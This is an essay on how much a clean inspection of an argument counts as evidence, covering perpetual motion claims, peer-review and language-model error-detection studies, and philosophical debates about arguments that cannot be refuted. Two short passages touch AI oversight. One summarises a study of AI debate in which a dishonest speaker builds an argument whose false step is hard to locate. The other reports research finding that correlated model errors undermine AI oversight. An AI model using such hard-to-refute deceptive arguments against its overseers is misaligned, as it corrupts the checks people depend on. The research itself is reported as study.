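Others have tried to prove Landauer's principle, and *Going Round in Circles* follows the dispute. Norton argued in 2005 that nobody had proved it, the philosopher James Ladyman and his colleagues offered a new proof, Norton rejected that proof, and Ladyman and Katie Robertson defended it. Norton then extended his criticism to a more general argument against such proofs. There is still no agreement even on which step in the demon's operation makes it fail. Kastner (2025), in *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement,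 Not Erasure*, a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, attributes the failure to measurement, as Szilard and Brillouin did.

Norton's own explanation does not involve information. Under the laws of mechanics, a set of possible starting states never shrinks as the molecules move. Vastly more arrangements of the molecules have the two boxes at equal temperatures than have one box hot and the other cold. A demon that ends each cycle in its original state would have to steer nearly all the arrangements in the larger set into the smaller one, which is too small to hold them. This argument does not assume the second law, so it gives a physicist a separate reason to expect the demon to fail.

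## How much it counts that no flaw was found

If someone checks the drawing of a wheel part by part and finds no mistake, a flaw becomes less likely, because the check might have revealed one. How much less likely depends on two numbers. The *prior probability* *s* is the probability that the argument for the design is sound, before anybody inspects it. The *detection rate* *d* is the probability that an inspection finds a flaw when there is one.

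Suppose an inspector looks at 1,000 arguments, half of them sound, and catches a quarter of the flawed ones. He passes all 500 sound arguments. Of the 500 flawed ones he catches 125 and passes 375. He has found nothing wrong with 875 arguments, and 375 of those, or 43 per cent, are flawed. In general,

P(flawed, given that nothing was found) = (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*) / [(1 − *s*)(1 − *d*) + *s*].

The numerator is the share of arguments that are flawed but in which he finds no flaw. The denominator adds the share that are sound, all of which he passes.

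| Prior probability *s* | Detection rate *d* | Chance of a flaw after a clean inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1% |
| One in a million | 0.99 | 99.99% |

A far better inspector, who catches 99 per cent of flaws, makes a great difference when the argument had an even chance of being sound, but almost none when the prior probability was one in a million. Among 100 million arguments with those odds, only 100 are sound. The inspector passes one per cent of the flawed ones, which is about a million, so nearly everything he passes is flawed.

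An inspection that finds no flaw multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − *d*. If the detection rate *d* is 99 per cent, odds of a million to one in favour of a flaw fall to 10,000 to one. A layperson and a physicist can therefore inspect the same wheel equally well, both find nothing, and still disagree about whether it will turn, because the evidence for the conservation of energy gives the physicist a much lower *s* to start with.

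An inventor can lower both numbers by adding parts. If each step of an argument independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, a 10-step argument has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, and a 100-step argument only 37 per cent. The longer argument is also harder to check. Read the Sequences' *Perpetual Motion Beliefs*, an essay that returns to the spaceship drive with the spreadsheet, makes this point about gears. Adding a gear makes the machine less efficient and may also stop the inventor from seeing why it can't work.

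The formula assumes that inspectors never object to a sound argument. If they do so at a rate *f*, a clean inspection multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*) instead. For example, if an inspector objects to 95 per cent of flawed arguments but also to 90 per cent of sound ones, the odds of a flaw only halve when he finds nothing. Starting from even odds, that leaves a 33 per cent chance of a flaw, where the simple formula would give five per cent.

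Some inspectors report flaws in most of what they check. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes an experiment in which three language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, received the full text of articles from eight journals. All three claimed that most of the articles contained "clear errors", and one did so for over 90 per cent of the articles in six of the journals. A manual check of some of these claims found that some identified real but minor slips, such as a missing decimal point, and others were wrong.

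### What reviewers miss

The detection rate of 25 per cent in the first row matches a real experiment. Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that the *BMJ*, a medical journal, had accepted, put eight weaknesses into it and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed this. The journal's editor, Smith (1997), reported in an editorial, *Peer review*, that nobody found more than five of the errors and 16 per cent of the reviewers found none.

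On these figures, a reviewer had about a 25 per cent chance of noticing any particular weakness, but an 84 per cent chance of noticing at least one of the eight. The formula uses the chance of finding at least one flaw, so a clean report on a paper with eight flaws would be fairly unusual. A paper with only one flaw of this kind would get past about three reviewers in four. If all the reviewers had been equally thorough, about 10 per cent would have missed all eight weaknesses (0.75⁸). The actual figure was 16 per cent, which suggests that some looked much less carefully than others.

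A larger trial at the same journal gave similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 reviewers to two kinds of training or to none, and sent them three papers with nine major errors in each. The reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine, or roughly 30 per cent, and training helped only slightly. Reviewers also varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the lowest of these averages, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review. They most often noticed a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60 per cent of reviewers who rejected a paper pointed out this error, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who did not reject the paper.

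Mathematicians don't always agree on what counts as a flaw, even though a proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), 109 research mathematicians judged a purported proof in undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially about whether it was valid, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. We can't calculate from this how often mathematicians detect flaws, because they disagreed partly about standards. This level of disagreement may also be untypical. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019), 94 mathematicians judged five arguments. They disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but largely agreed about proofs of the usual kind.

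### What language models miss

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on language models in *FLAWS*. To make 713 test cases, they had models rewrite passages in recent machine learning papers so that a central claim no longer held. They then asked five models, some of which had also done the rewriting, to point to the error. The best, GPT 5, included the right passage among its first three guesses in 19.2 per cent of cases and among its first ten in 39.1 per cent.

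Planted errors may differ from the ones people make, so *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) uses 29 known mistakes in proofs or equations, from 26 papers in mathematics and computer science, that had already led to corrections or retractions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them with a single request. The Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into parts and uses more computation on the harder ones, found 26 of the 29 (89.7 per cent).

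That is the highest rate in any of these studies, but Google's researchers were testing their own tool on a small sample. Their test could include only errors that somebody had already found, so it doesn't show how the tool would do with errors that every human reader has missed. The tool also raises false alarms. When authors tried it on papers they were about to submit to a conference on theoretical computer science, only 56 per cent of the 124 who answered a survey described its comments as mostly or entirely factual. Some authors at the two conferences that tried the tool reported that it had marked a correct argument as wrong.

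Models have particular trouble rejecting bad proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) asked them to judge proofs written by other models and explain each verdict. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected only 55.8 per cent of the invalid proofs for an acceptable reason. Models sometimes gave the right verdict with a wrong or incomplete explanation, as John Phin did when he blamed friction for the failure of the buoyant rope.

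Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested eleven systems, some of them the same model with different settings, on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Litvak notes that the best system in a University of Chicago study caught a very similar share, 71.6 per cent. That study, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields. The researchers checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged only 33 to be definite errors, so some of the errors the systems apparently missed may not have been errors.

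None of the inspectors in these studies, human or machine, caught 99 per cent of flaws, the rate in the second row of the table, though newer models may well do better. Even if an inspector catches 90 per cent of flaws, an argument that began with an even chance of being sound still has a nine per cent chance of being flawed after a clean inspection.

### A second inspector

One remedy is to ask somebody else to look. If two inspectors miss flaws independently, we can multiply their miss rates. Two reviewers who each catch 25 per cent of flaws will together miss 56 per cent, so if neither finds a flaw, the chance that there is one falls from 43 per cent to 36. With ten such reviewers it falls to about five per cent. If three independent inspectors with detection rates of 99 per cent found nothing, million-to-one odds of a flaw would fall to even odds. In principle, enough independent inspection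 can overcome any prior probability.

In practice, inspectors tend to miss the same things. The chance that two of them miss a flaw is

P(both miss) = P(one misses) × P(the other misses, given that the first has missed),

and the last term is larger when they share a blind spot. Suppose five per cent of flaws are invisible to everybody. Then no number of inspectors can reduce the combined miss rate below five per cent, and million-to-one odds can never fall below 50,000 to one. David Jones created a blind spot of this kind on purpose when he filled his wheels with misleading parts.

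If Litvak's eleven systems had missed errors independently, all of them would have missed a typical error about once in 6,500 times, so together they should have caught all 100 errors. They caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. The systems had only the edited paper, and nothing on the page was wrong. A drawing of an overbalanced wheel can mislead in the same way, by leaving out the lift that brings a weight back to the top.

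Pooling the systems still helped a lot, since the best one alone caught 71. But together they made 3,641 comments, about 39 for every planted error they caught. Litvak did not measure how many comments were false, though many were probably duplicates or pointed out real faults in the original papers. If a person has to check them all, that person's own detection rate matters again.

Other studies have measured blind spots by asking models questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*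 (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Agreement among models can still be useful when it is rarely wrong. On 198 science questions, a panel of models in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) was unanimous and wrong only six times, and two of those were not genuine shared errors. In the other four, the models all followed the same convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting an energy per mole. Answering questions differs from looking for flaws, so these figures don't apply directly, but they suggest that ten models are worth much less than ten independent inspectors.

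### Kempe's proof

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that countries with a common border never have the same colour. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found in 1890 that it was wrong.

Kempe relied on the fact that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. He set this country aside and coloured the rest with four colours. To free a colour for it, he exchanged two colours throughout a connected block of countries, turning the blue ones yellow and the yellow ones blue. Such an exchange never gives two bordering countries the same colour. When five neighbours used all four colours, he sometimes needed two exchanges. He showed that, for each exchange, a chain of countries in other colours separated the block from a neighbour whose colour had to stay the same.

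Each exchange works by itself, but the first can recolour a country in the wall around the second block, and the second exchange may then spread too far. Heawood drew a map on which the method fails. A reader who checked the exchanges separately would have found both correct, as with the separate claims of the inventor with the weighted bars.

Kempe's readers also knew of no principle that his conclusion violated. Nobody had found a map that needed a fifth colour, so they had no reason to start with a low *s*. Even a different proof of the same result would not have helped them, because the one Peter Guthrie Tait published in 1880 also had a gap, which Julius Petersen didn't find until 1891. We can't calculate a detection rate from this episode, because we don't know how many people checked the proofs closely. But it shows that a flaw can survive for years in a short published argument that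 experts are free to examine.

### Knowing that a number has factors

We can sometimes prove that a flaw exists without knowing where it is. Arithmetic has an exact example. A prime number has no divisors except 1 and itself, and a composite number has others. The seventeenth-century French mathematician Pierre de Fermat discovered that if *p* is prime and *a* is not a multiple of *p*, then dividing *a*^(*p*−1) by *p* leaves remainder 1.

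We can use this to test 91. Since 2¹² = 4,096 = 45 × 91 + 1, 2¹² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 91, and so does 2⁸⁴, which is (2¹²)⁷. Therefore 2⁹⁰, which is 2⁸⁴ × 2⁶, leaves the same remainder as 2⁶, which is 64. If 91 were prime, the remainder would be 1, so 91 is composite. The calculation proves this without giving us the factors, 7 and 13.

Fermat's test also meets the formula's assumption exactly, because a prime never fails it. A composite number can pass, as 91 does if we use 3 instead of 2, because 3⁶ = 729 = 8 × 91 + 1 and so 3⁹⁰ leaves remainder 1. Of the numbers from 1 to 90, 54 show that 91 is composite and 36 do not, so a number chosen at random detects it 60 per cent of the time. Ten independent choices would all miss only about once in 9,500 times. A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of *a* that shares no factor with them, so repeating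 the test hardly helps if such a number has only large factors.

Anyone can find the factors of 91 in a minute, but nobody is known to have found those of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a challenge. A computer can quickly show that RSA-2048 is composite. The smallest prime factor of RSA-2048 is either at most a given number *X* or above it. If we choose *X* so that both seem equally likely, nobody can say which is true. Anyone who could tell for every *X* could find the factor by repeatedly halving the range, which would take about 1,000 questions.

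In *Debate update*, a study of debates as a way to check AI systems, Barnes and Christiano describe a bad argument that is hard to fault. A dishonest speaker says that the number RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above *X*, and therefore has none. An honest opponent can prove that the conclusion is false, so he knows that at least one step is false too, but he can't say which. The dishonest speaker may present this as a weakness in the opponent's case.

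The speaker can also complain that the opponent's proof might contain a mistake that nobody has found. Barnes and Christiano point out that mathematicians can check the proof behind a primality test, so they would probably have found any mistake in it, whereas finding the false step about *X* is as hard as factoring the number. Failing to find that step is therefore almost no evidence that the argument is sound. In the formula, *d* is high for the primality proof and close to zero for the argument about *X*.

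### Flawed arguments for true conclusions

The formula gives the probability that an argument is flawed, not the probability that its conclusion is false, and the two can be very different. Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map was flawed, but its conclusion is true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with the help of a computer.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate the two questions with a formula:

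P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|¬*A*)P(¬*A*).

*X* is now the event or claim in question, *A* is the proposition that the argument about it is sound, and ¬*A* is the proposition that it is not. P(*X*|*A*) is the probability of *X* if the argument is sound. If the argument is supposed to prove *X*, this is 1.

Suppose a mathematician in 1889 was 90 per cent sure of Kempe's proof, and thought the four-colour claim had a 70 per cent chance of being true even if the proof failed. His confidence in the claim would have been 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 97 per cent. After Heawood's discovery it would have dropped to 70 per cent. For a perpetual motion machine, P(*X*|¬*A*) is tiny, because the inventor's argument is almost the only reason to expect the machine to run. Once that argument fails, confidence in the machine should drop almost to zero.

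Ord and colleagues were concerned with arguments that a disaster is very unlikely. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is only P(*X*|*A*), the probability if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A mistake could also mean that the risk is lower than reported, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion and could rise by far more.

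They apply this to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared that it might create a hypothetical kind of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, far larger than the risk it calculated.

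The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case. It had used the Earth's survival as evidence that natural collisions of this kind are harmless, but people can only ever observe a planet that has survived, however dangerous the collisions are. After correcting for this, they got a risk below one in a trillion per year. The safety case's conclusion still held, as Kempe's did, even though the argument for it was flawed.

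The same formula applies to a physicist who rejects a machine by appeal to a principle. Suppose there is a five per cent chance that she has overlooked an energy source. If she has, she might still give a wheel of weights that is supposed to saw wood all day only a one in a thousand chance of working, since the source would have to be powerful as well as hidden. The wheel's overall chance is then one in 20,000. James Cox's clock needs hardly any power, so an overlooked source could easily be enough, and she would have to put the chance that it keeps running at close to five per cent.

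The prior probability of one in a million rests on a principle, and the case for that principle could be mistaken. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the principle does not apply, and that the inventor's argument would then have an even chance of being sound. Then *s* rises from one in a million to about one in 2,000. After a clean inspection with a detection rate of 99 per cent, the chance of a flaw is about 95 per cent instead of 99.99 per cent.

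Nobody has grounds for that much doubt about weights on a wheel, but one chance in a thousand would be modest for a principle with less evidence behind it. Nearly all of the remaining five per cent comes from doubt about the principle, so a physicist in that position would do better to test the principle than to recheck the drawing.

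## The philosophical dispute over resisting an argument one cannot refute

A physicist who rejects a perpetual motion wheel without finding its flaw relies on a law that thousands of measurements support. Philosophers disagree about the more general case of someone who follows an argument carefully, finds every step convincing and still thinks the conclusion is false. Some say she must change her mind, while others say she can know that the argument is wrong without knowing where.

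### Plato's rule

Speakers in Plato's dialogues often say that a person must either refute an argument or accept it. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl collects several examples in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*. In the *Republic*, one speaker proposes that he and his companions either refute their own argument or never say that a disease can destroy the soul. In the *Sophist*, a speaker says that anyone who cannot refute him "should say just what we say".

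The rule is appealing because there seems to be no point in arguing with somebody who ignores it. Fantl's example is a conspiracy theorist who says that Lee Harvey Oswald could not have fired three shots at President Kennedy in 5.6 seconds, because his rifle took 2.3 seconds per shot and three shots would take 6.9. The usual reply is that the clock starts with the first shot, so Oswald needed time for only two more, or 4.6 seconds. Suppose the theorist agrees with each step of this reply but insists that it must be wrong somewhere. If he then says he has an open mind, we won't believe him.

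The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill asked for less than Plato's speakers did. He thought that someone who cannot answer the other side's reasons should suspend judgement, not change sides. For Fantl, an open-minded person need only be willing to lower her confidence significantly if she spends time on an argument, finds the steps compelling and can't find a flaw. Anyone unwilling to do this is closed-minded, but Fantl argues that such closed-mindedness is often right.

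People can also obey Plato's rule without ever changing their minds. Someone who believes that vaccines cause autism may hear dozens of arguments against his view and think he has found a flaw in every one, so he never meets an argument he considers unrefuted. Fantl still calls him closed-minded, because only some bias could explain why he finds flaws so easily on one side and not the other.

### Motion, baldness and 1 = 0

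More seriously, the rule would require people to accept absurd conclusions. In the fifth century BC, Zeno of Elea argued that nothing moves. To cross a room, a walker must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on. There are infinitely many stages, and nobody can finish infinitely many stages, so the walker never arrives.

Mathematicians now answer that ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to exactly 1, and that at a steady speed the times also add up to a finite total. Some philosophers doubt that the sum fully answers Zeno. Mathematicians did not define such sums precisely until the nineteenth century, but people before then already knew that they had moved when they walked across a room.

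The sorites, named after the Greek word for a heap, is just as hard to fault. A man with no hair is bald. Adding one hair never turns a bald man into one who isn't bald. If we add hairs one at a time, we must conclude that a man with 100,000 hairs is bald. Philosophers still disagree about what is wrong with this argument.

Some trick proofs use only school algebra:

*x* = 1

*x*² = *x*

*x*² − 1 = *x* − 1

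(*x* − 1)(*x* + 1) = *x* − 1

*x* + 1 = 1

*x* = 0

Since *x* is 1, it follows that 1 = 0. The mistake comes between the fourth and fifth lines, where the proof divides both sides by *x* − 1, which is zero. A student who hasn't noticed this still knows that 1 does not equal 0. People are right to deny the conclusions of both the trick proof and the sorites, although only the trick proof has an agreed diagnosis.

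### Moore's reversal

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore gave a general reason for resisting such arguments. A valid argument cannot have true premises and a false conclusion, but this doesn't tell us whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise. Moore was more certain that he had a hand in front of him than of any premise a sceptic might use to show that he did not know it. He therefore rejected the sceptic's conclusion and inferred that at least one of the premises was false. When he discussed Bertrand Russell's argument for scepticism, he said which premise he suspected, but according to Fantl he didn't much care where the argument went wrong.

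Probability shows what this reversal commits him to. If the premises entail the conclusion, then

P(conclusion false) ≤ P(premise 1 false) + … + P(premise *n* false).

Suppose an argument has four premises and Moore is 99.9 per cent sure that its conclusion is false. His doubts about the premises must add up to at least 99.9 per cent, so he must give at least one of them about a 25 per cent chance of being false. He cannot consistently be 95 per cent sure of each premise, however plausible each one looks by itself. But he can't work out from these figures alone which premise to doubt.

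It also helps explain why the sorites is so hard to diagnose. With 100,000 steps, the doubts can add up to certainty that some step is false, even if each step has only a one in 100,000 chance of being false. Someone who is sure that the conclusion is false can therefore be almost sure of every step, and may never find one that seems wrong by looking at them one at a time.

Anyone can say that he finds an argument's conclusion less credible than the denial of one of its premises, so we need to know when he is entitled to say it. In a 2005 passage that Fantl quotes, the philosopher Thomas Kelly suggests asking why the reader has not found a flaw. There may be no flaw, or there may be one that the reader cannot see. If the reader's own limitations are the better explanation, Kelly says, he should keep his belief. Kelly calls this an "unusually modest" kind of dogmatism, because the reader keeps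 his belief by doubting his own ability to judge the argument.

It is much easier to believe that a reader of Zeno's argument has missed something about infinity than that nobody has ever crossed a room. A reader's limitations are a poorer explanation for his failure to find a flaw in a short argument on a subject he knows well. Like the formula for a clean inspection, Kelly's test therefore depends on the prior probability of a flaw and the rate at which the reader detects flaws.

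### The dogmatism paradox

If a person can know that an argument is misleading before finding its flaw, he might seem entitled to ignore every argument against what he knows. Gilbert Harman published this puzzle in 1973, and philosophers usually credit it to Saul Kripke. In Harman's example, I know that Tom stole a book from the library. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. I know that Tom stole the book.
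2. If Tom stole the book, any evidence that he did not is misleading.
3. So I know that any evidence that Tom did not steal the book is misleading.
4. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
5. So I should disregard any evidence that Tom did not steal the book.

The conclusion would let me ignore all later evidence about anything I had ever come to know.

Harman answered that new evidence can change what I know. Suppose I saw Tom leave with the book, and the librarian then tells me that Tom has an identical twin who was there that day. I no longer know that Tom was the thief, so I no longer know that the librarian's evidence is misleading. The third step stops being true once she speaks, which is when I would need it to dismiss what she said.

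Roy Sorensen defended a similar answer. Before the librarian speaks, I know that if somebody clears Tom, that person is mistaken. Usually, someone who knows an "if–then" statement and learns that the "if" part is true can conclude the "then" part. But when I learn that somebody has cleared Tom, I lose my reason for believing the "if–then" statement, so I can't use it to conclude that the person is mistaken. Sorensen called this kind of knowledge "junk knowledge".

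These answers deal with evidence I have already received. They don't explain what would be wrong with leaving the library before the librarian can speak, in order to keep my knowledge. A sensible reply is that listening takes a minute and accusing the wrong man would be a serious mistake, so I should stay if there is even a small chance that I'm wrong.

### Fantl's case for keeping one's belief

Fantl accepts Harman's answer for evidence that one had no reason to expect, such as the librarian's. But clever people look for convincing arguments on both sides of any controversial question, so a layperson should expect some arguments for the false side to look flawless to him. If he knows the truth even though he expects this, actually meeting such an argument will often make little difference.

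Fantl compares this with a scene in *The Lord of the Rings*. Sam Gamgee looks into a magic mirror, sees destruction in his homeland and wants to go home. Galadriel, who owns the mirror, reminds him that he already knew such things might be happening when he chose to travel on.

People sometimes keep their knowledge because they have evidence that others lack. A murderer who learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon may have no idea how they got there, but he remembers committing the crime. Fantl goes further and argues that someone can keep his knowledge even when many people who had all his evidence would still find the opposing argument convincing. He applies this to disputed questions in politics, religion and science as well as to trick proofs.

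Fantl's claim applies only to a person who knew something to begin with, and his argument doesn't establish that for any particular belief. Even then, a person who only just had enough evidence to know something may lose that knowledge when he meets a good opposing argument.

Fantl's most surprising claim is that a lack of expertise can protect knowledge. Suppose a novice and an expert are both 99 per cent sure that an argument is misleading, and neither finds a flaw in it. The novice would miss the flaw in most misleading arguments, so his failure tells him very little. With some invented figures, the calculation from the previous section gives:

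| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a misleading argument looks flawless | 90% | 2% |
| Chance that a sound argument looks flawless | 95% | 95% |
| Confidence that the argument misleads, before reading it | 99% | 99% |
| Confidence after finding no flaw | 98.9% | 68% |

The expert will find the flaw in most of the misleading arguments she reads, so when she finds none, she should be much less sure of her original view. Fantl concludes that writers who want to convince a novice should teach him the best objections and how to judge them, because if he then finds no flaw, he has a much better reason to think that there is none.

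### Doubting one's own reasoning

The figures in the table reflect only the fact that the argument looks flawless. The novice has also read the argument, which may contain good evidence. Fantl uses the idea of higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is, to explain why the novice can set that evidence aside.

The philosopher David Christensen describes a woman who solves a logic puzzle and then learns that she has taken a drug that makes 80 per cent of people get nearly all such puzzles wrong. In fact she is one of the 20 per cent it doesn't affect, and her reasoning was correct. Christensen thinks her confidence should still drop sharply, because she can't tell which group she is in. In his view, she should temporarily set aside the puzzle's clues, even though they prove her answer.

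Christensen's subject is competent but has reason to doubt her competence. The philosopher Roger White worries that the case for doubt gives her too little credit for having reasoned correctly. Fantl thinks that case is stronger for a novice who follows a difficult statistical argument, because the novice really isn't competent to judge it.

But if the novice should distrust his reasoning about the opposing argument, perhaps he should also distrust the reasoning behind his own belief. Fantl replies that the two may rest on different kinds of evidence. A layperson who believes that humans are warming the climate may be unable to assess climate data, but he can often tell whether scientists agree and whether they are sincere. If a lone critic shows him a technical argument against warming, he can set it aside and keep relying on the scientists' testimony. He could not do this if he had formed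 his belief by reading the data himself, because he would have been no more skilled at judging the data than at judging the critic's argument.

Even a novice can't dismiss everything he is unable to judge. Fantl discusses a patient whose surgeon tells him that a bone in his wrist is broken. The patient's employer sends him to the company doctor, and on her desk he sees his X-ray with the note "No visible fracture". He can't read X-rays, but he should no longer be sure that the bone is broken. Fantl explains that the patient had no reason to expect this evidence. If he had expected the company doctor to produce such an X-ray whether or not the bone was broken, it would count for much less. Likewise, a convincing drawing of a perpetual motion machine should have little effect on a reader who knows that inventors have produced them for centuries.

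Fantl admits that inexperience doesn't explain why we can reject the proof that 1 = 0, since most readers can do the algebra. Even a mathematician who can't find the flaw in a new proof of this kind has no reason to doubt that 1 and 0 are different. She is entitled to reject the proof because the evidence against its conclusion is so strong, and her skill at finding flaws hardly matters.

### Ballantyne's and McCormick's objections

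Nathan Ballantyne, a philosopher who works on how people should conduct inquiry, agrees that knowledge can survive an argument one can't fault, but disagrees about why. A reader may be unable to find the flaw in an article by scientists paid by the tobacco industry and still know that smoking causes cancer. Ballantyne thinks the reader can dismiss the article because he knows what medical experts have concluded and who funded the scientists, not because he is ignorant of statistics.

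Ballantyne also imagines an honest amateur reflecting on his own position. If the amateur had studied the subject and still found the argument flawless, he would have had to change his mind, at least a little. It seems odd that he can keep his confidence only because he hasn't studied it.

Fantl agrees that experts should take failing to find the flaw more seriously than novices should. But he replies that an amateur who still knows the conclusion is false can presume that an expert would find the mistake. If the amateur learns that an expert looked for it and failed, that is new evidence, and the amateur may lose this knowledge too. This reply is good when experts have examined the argument or could easily do so, but it is much weaker when the amateur has no idea what they would say.

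An earlier example of Ballantyne's, which Fantl discusses, makes this difficulty clearer. Someone studied an economic question fifteen years ago and reached a careful opinion. He now searches for recent work and finds thousands of results, hundreds of them relevant, but reads none. His old reasons still seem right to him, but he knows he has not seen a great deal of the evidence. Ballantyne thinks that beliefs about controversial questions in economics or philosophy rarely stay rational in this situation. Fantl thinks they do so more often, and points to people who know that the Holocaust happened without reading the literature that denies it. That example supports Fantl's view only up to a point, because most people know that historians have examined the denials, and the person with the old economic opinion has no similar assurance about the work he hasn't read.

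Miriam Schleifer McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, objects to a different part of the book. Fantl argues that people who know an argument is misleading should often refuse to discuss it. If they say nothing could change their minds, the other person will stop listening, and if they hide this, they deceive him. McCormick thinks they can often avoid both problems. Her example is a friend who loses a job, spends months at home and begins to repeat claims from QAnon, an American conspiracy theory. She thinks we can ask how the friend came to believe these claims and hope to change his mind without pretending that he might change ours. Similarly, if we were worried about a friend who used heroin, we would not pretend to be open to its benefits.

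Fantl replied that this is possible but difficult. The friend thinks he has discovered something important and wants an answer to each of his points. If he knew the other person had no intention of learning from him, he might reasonably lose interest.

This dispute is about how to treat people, not whether someone can still know a claim is true when they can't refute an argument against it. But it shows that a person can reject an argument and still discuss it, as Donald Simanek does with inventors' designs.

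### Scott Alexander's learned helplessness

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described the amateur's problem from experience in his essay "Epistemic Learned Helplessness". He had read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around the idea that Venus had passed close to the Earth within human memory. Alexander found the books convincing until he read a rebuttal, which made him wonder how he had ever believed Velikovsky. A reply to the rebuttal convinced him again, and he kept changing his mind as he read further replies.

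He concluded that, in this field, finding an argument convincing was no evidence that it was true. If false arguments sound as good to him as true ones, the table's two chances of an argument looking flawless are equal, and hearing a good argument should not change his confidence. He decided to believe the professional historians and archaeologists, since he did not want to spend decades learning enough to judge for himself.

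The title refers to experiments in which animals stop trying to escape a shock after learning that nothing they do makes a difference. Alexander thinks most people have learned something similar about clever arguments, and that this is usually sensible. Someone who acts on every argument he can't answer is easily taken in by cults and swindlers.

Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and he wants some people to take unusual ideas seriously, because otherwise a correct new idea would never spread. His advice to ignore some arguments works best where a field has experts with a good record and readers know they can't judge its arguments themselves. Following it would have misled a reader in 1885 who wondered whether Alfred Kempe had proved the four-colour theorem, since experts then accepted his flawed proof.

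### When a crank says the same thing

Suppose a physicist takes an inventor through the proof that gravity does no net work on a weight over a full turn of a wheel. The inventor accepts each step and cannot find a mistake, but he says there must be one because he knows his wheel will turn. He adds that he is no mathematician, so it isn't surprising that he can't find it.

Plato's rule would require the inventor to give up his wheel, but it would also require a student who can't find the flaw in the trick proof to accept that 1 = 0. Moore's reversal doesn't stop the inventor. He finds it more credible that the proof against his wheel contains a subtle error than that the wheel will stand still, and Moore's method is to reject whatever one finds less credible.

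Kelly's test does better, because the inventor has to explain why the mistake has stayed hidden. His lack of mathematics explains why he didn't find it, but not why generations of physicists and engineers, who had every chance to notice it, also missed it. A student who can't fault the trick proof doesn't have this problem, since other people can show her the division by zero.

Fantl can say that the inventor doesn't know that his wheel will turn, since it won't. But the inventor can't use this fact to correct himself, because he feels as sure as someone who does know. Ballantyne also raised this problem, and Fantl answered that people can misapply any true rule. For example, it is safe to give someone with a peanut allergy a dish that contains no peanuts, even though a cook who is wrong about the ingredients may do harm by following that rule. This is a fair defence of Fantl's principle,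 but while the cook can check the ingredients by reading the label, the inventor still needs some way to check whether he knows.

Fantl's point about different kinds of evidence distinguishes the inventor from a layperson who trusts physicists. The inventor's belief in his wheel and the physicist's proof against it both rest on reasoning about weights and levers. If the inventor isn't competent to judge the proof, he isn't competent to judge his own design either, so he can't use his incompetence to dismiss the proof and keep his belief in the wheel. The layperson can consistently say he isn't competent to judge an argument he can't refute, because he never relied on his own reasoning about mechanics.

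An inventor could avoid this by relying on other people's testimony. Perhaps he belongs to a group whose leaders assure him that such wheels work and that physicists are hiding the fact. He then seems to have the same kind of evidence as the layperson. Christensen's work on disagreement suggests a way to compare the two cases. When two people disagree, each should judge the other's reliability on grounds that don't depend on the matter in dispute. Physicists have a record of predicting how engines, bridges and satellites will behave, and the inventor can check much of it without first settling whether his wheel works. If his leaders can point only to wheels that nobody else has seen run, he has no independent reason to trust them over the physicists.

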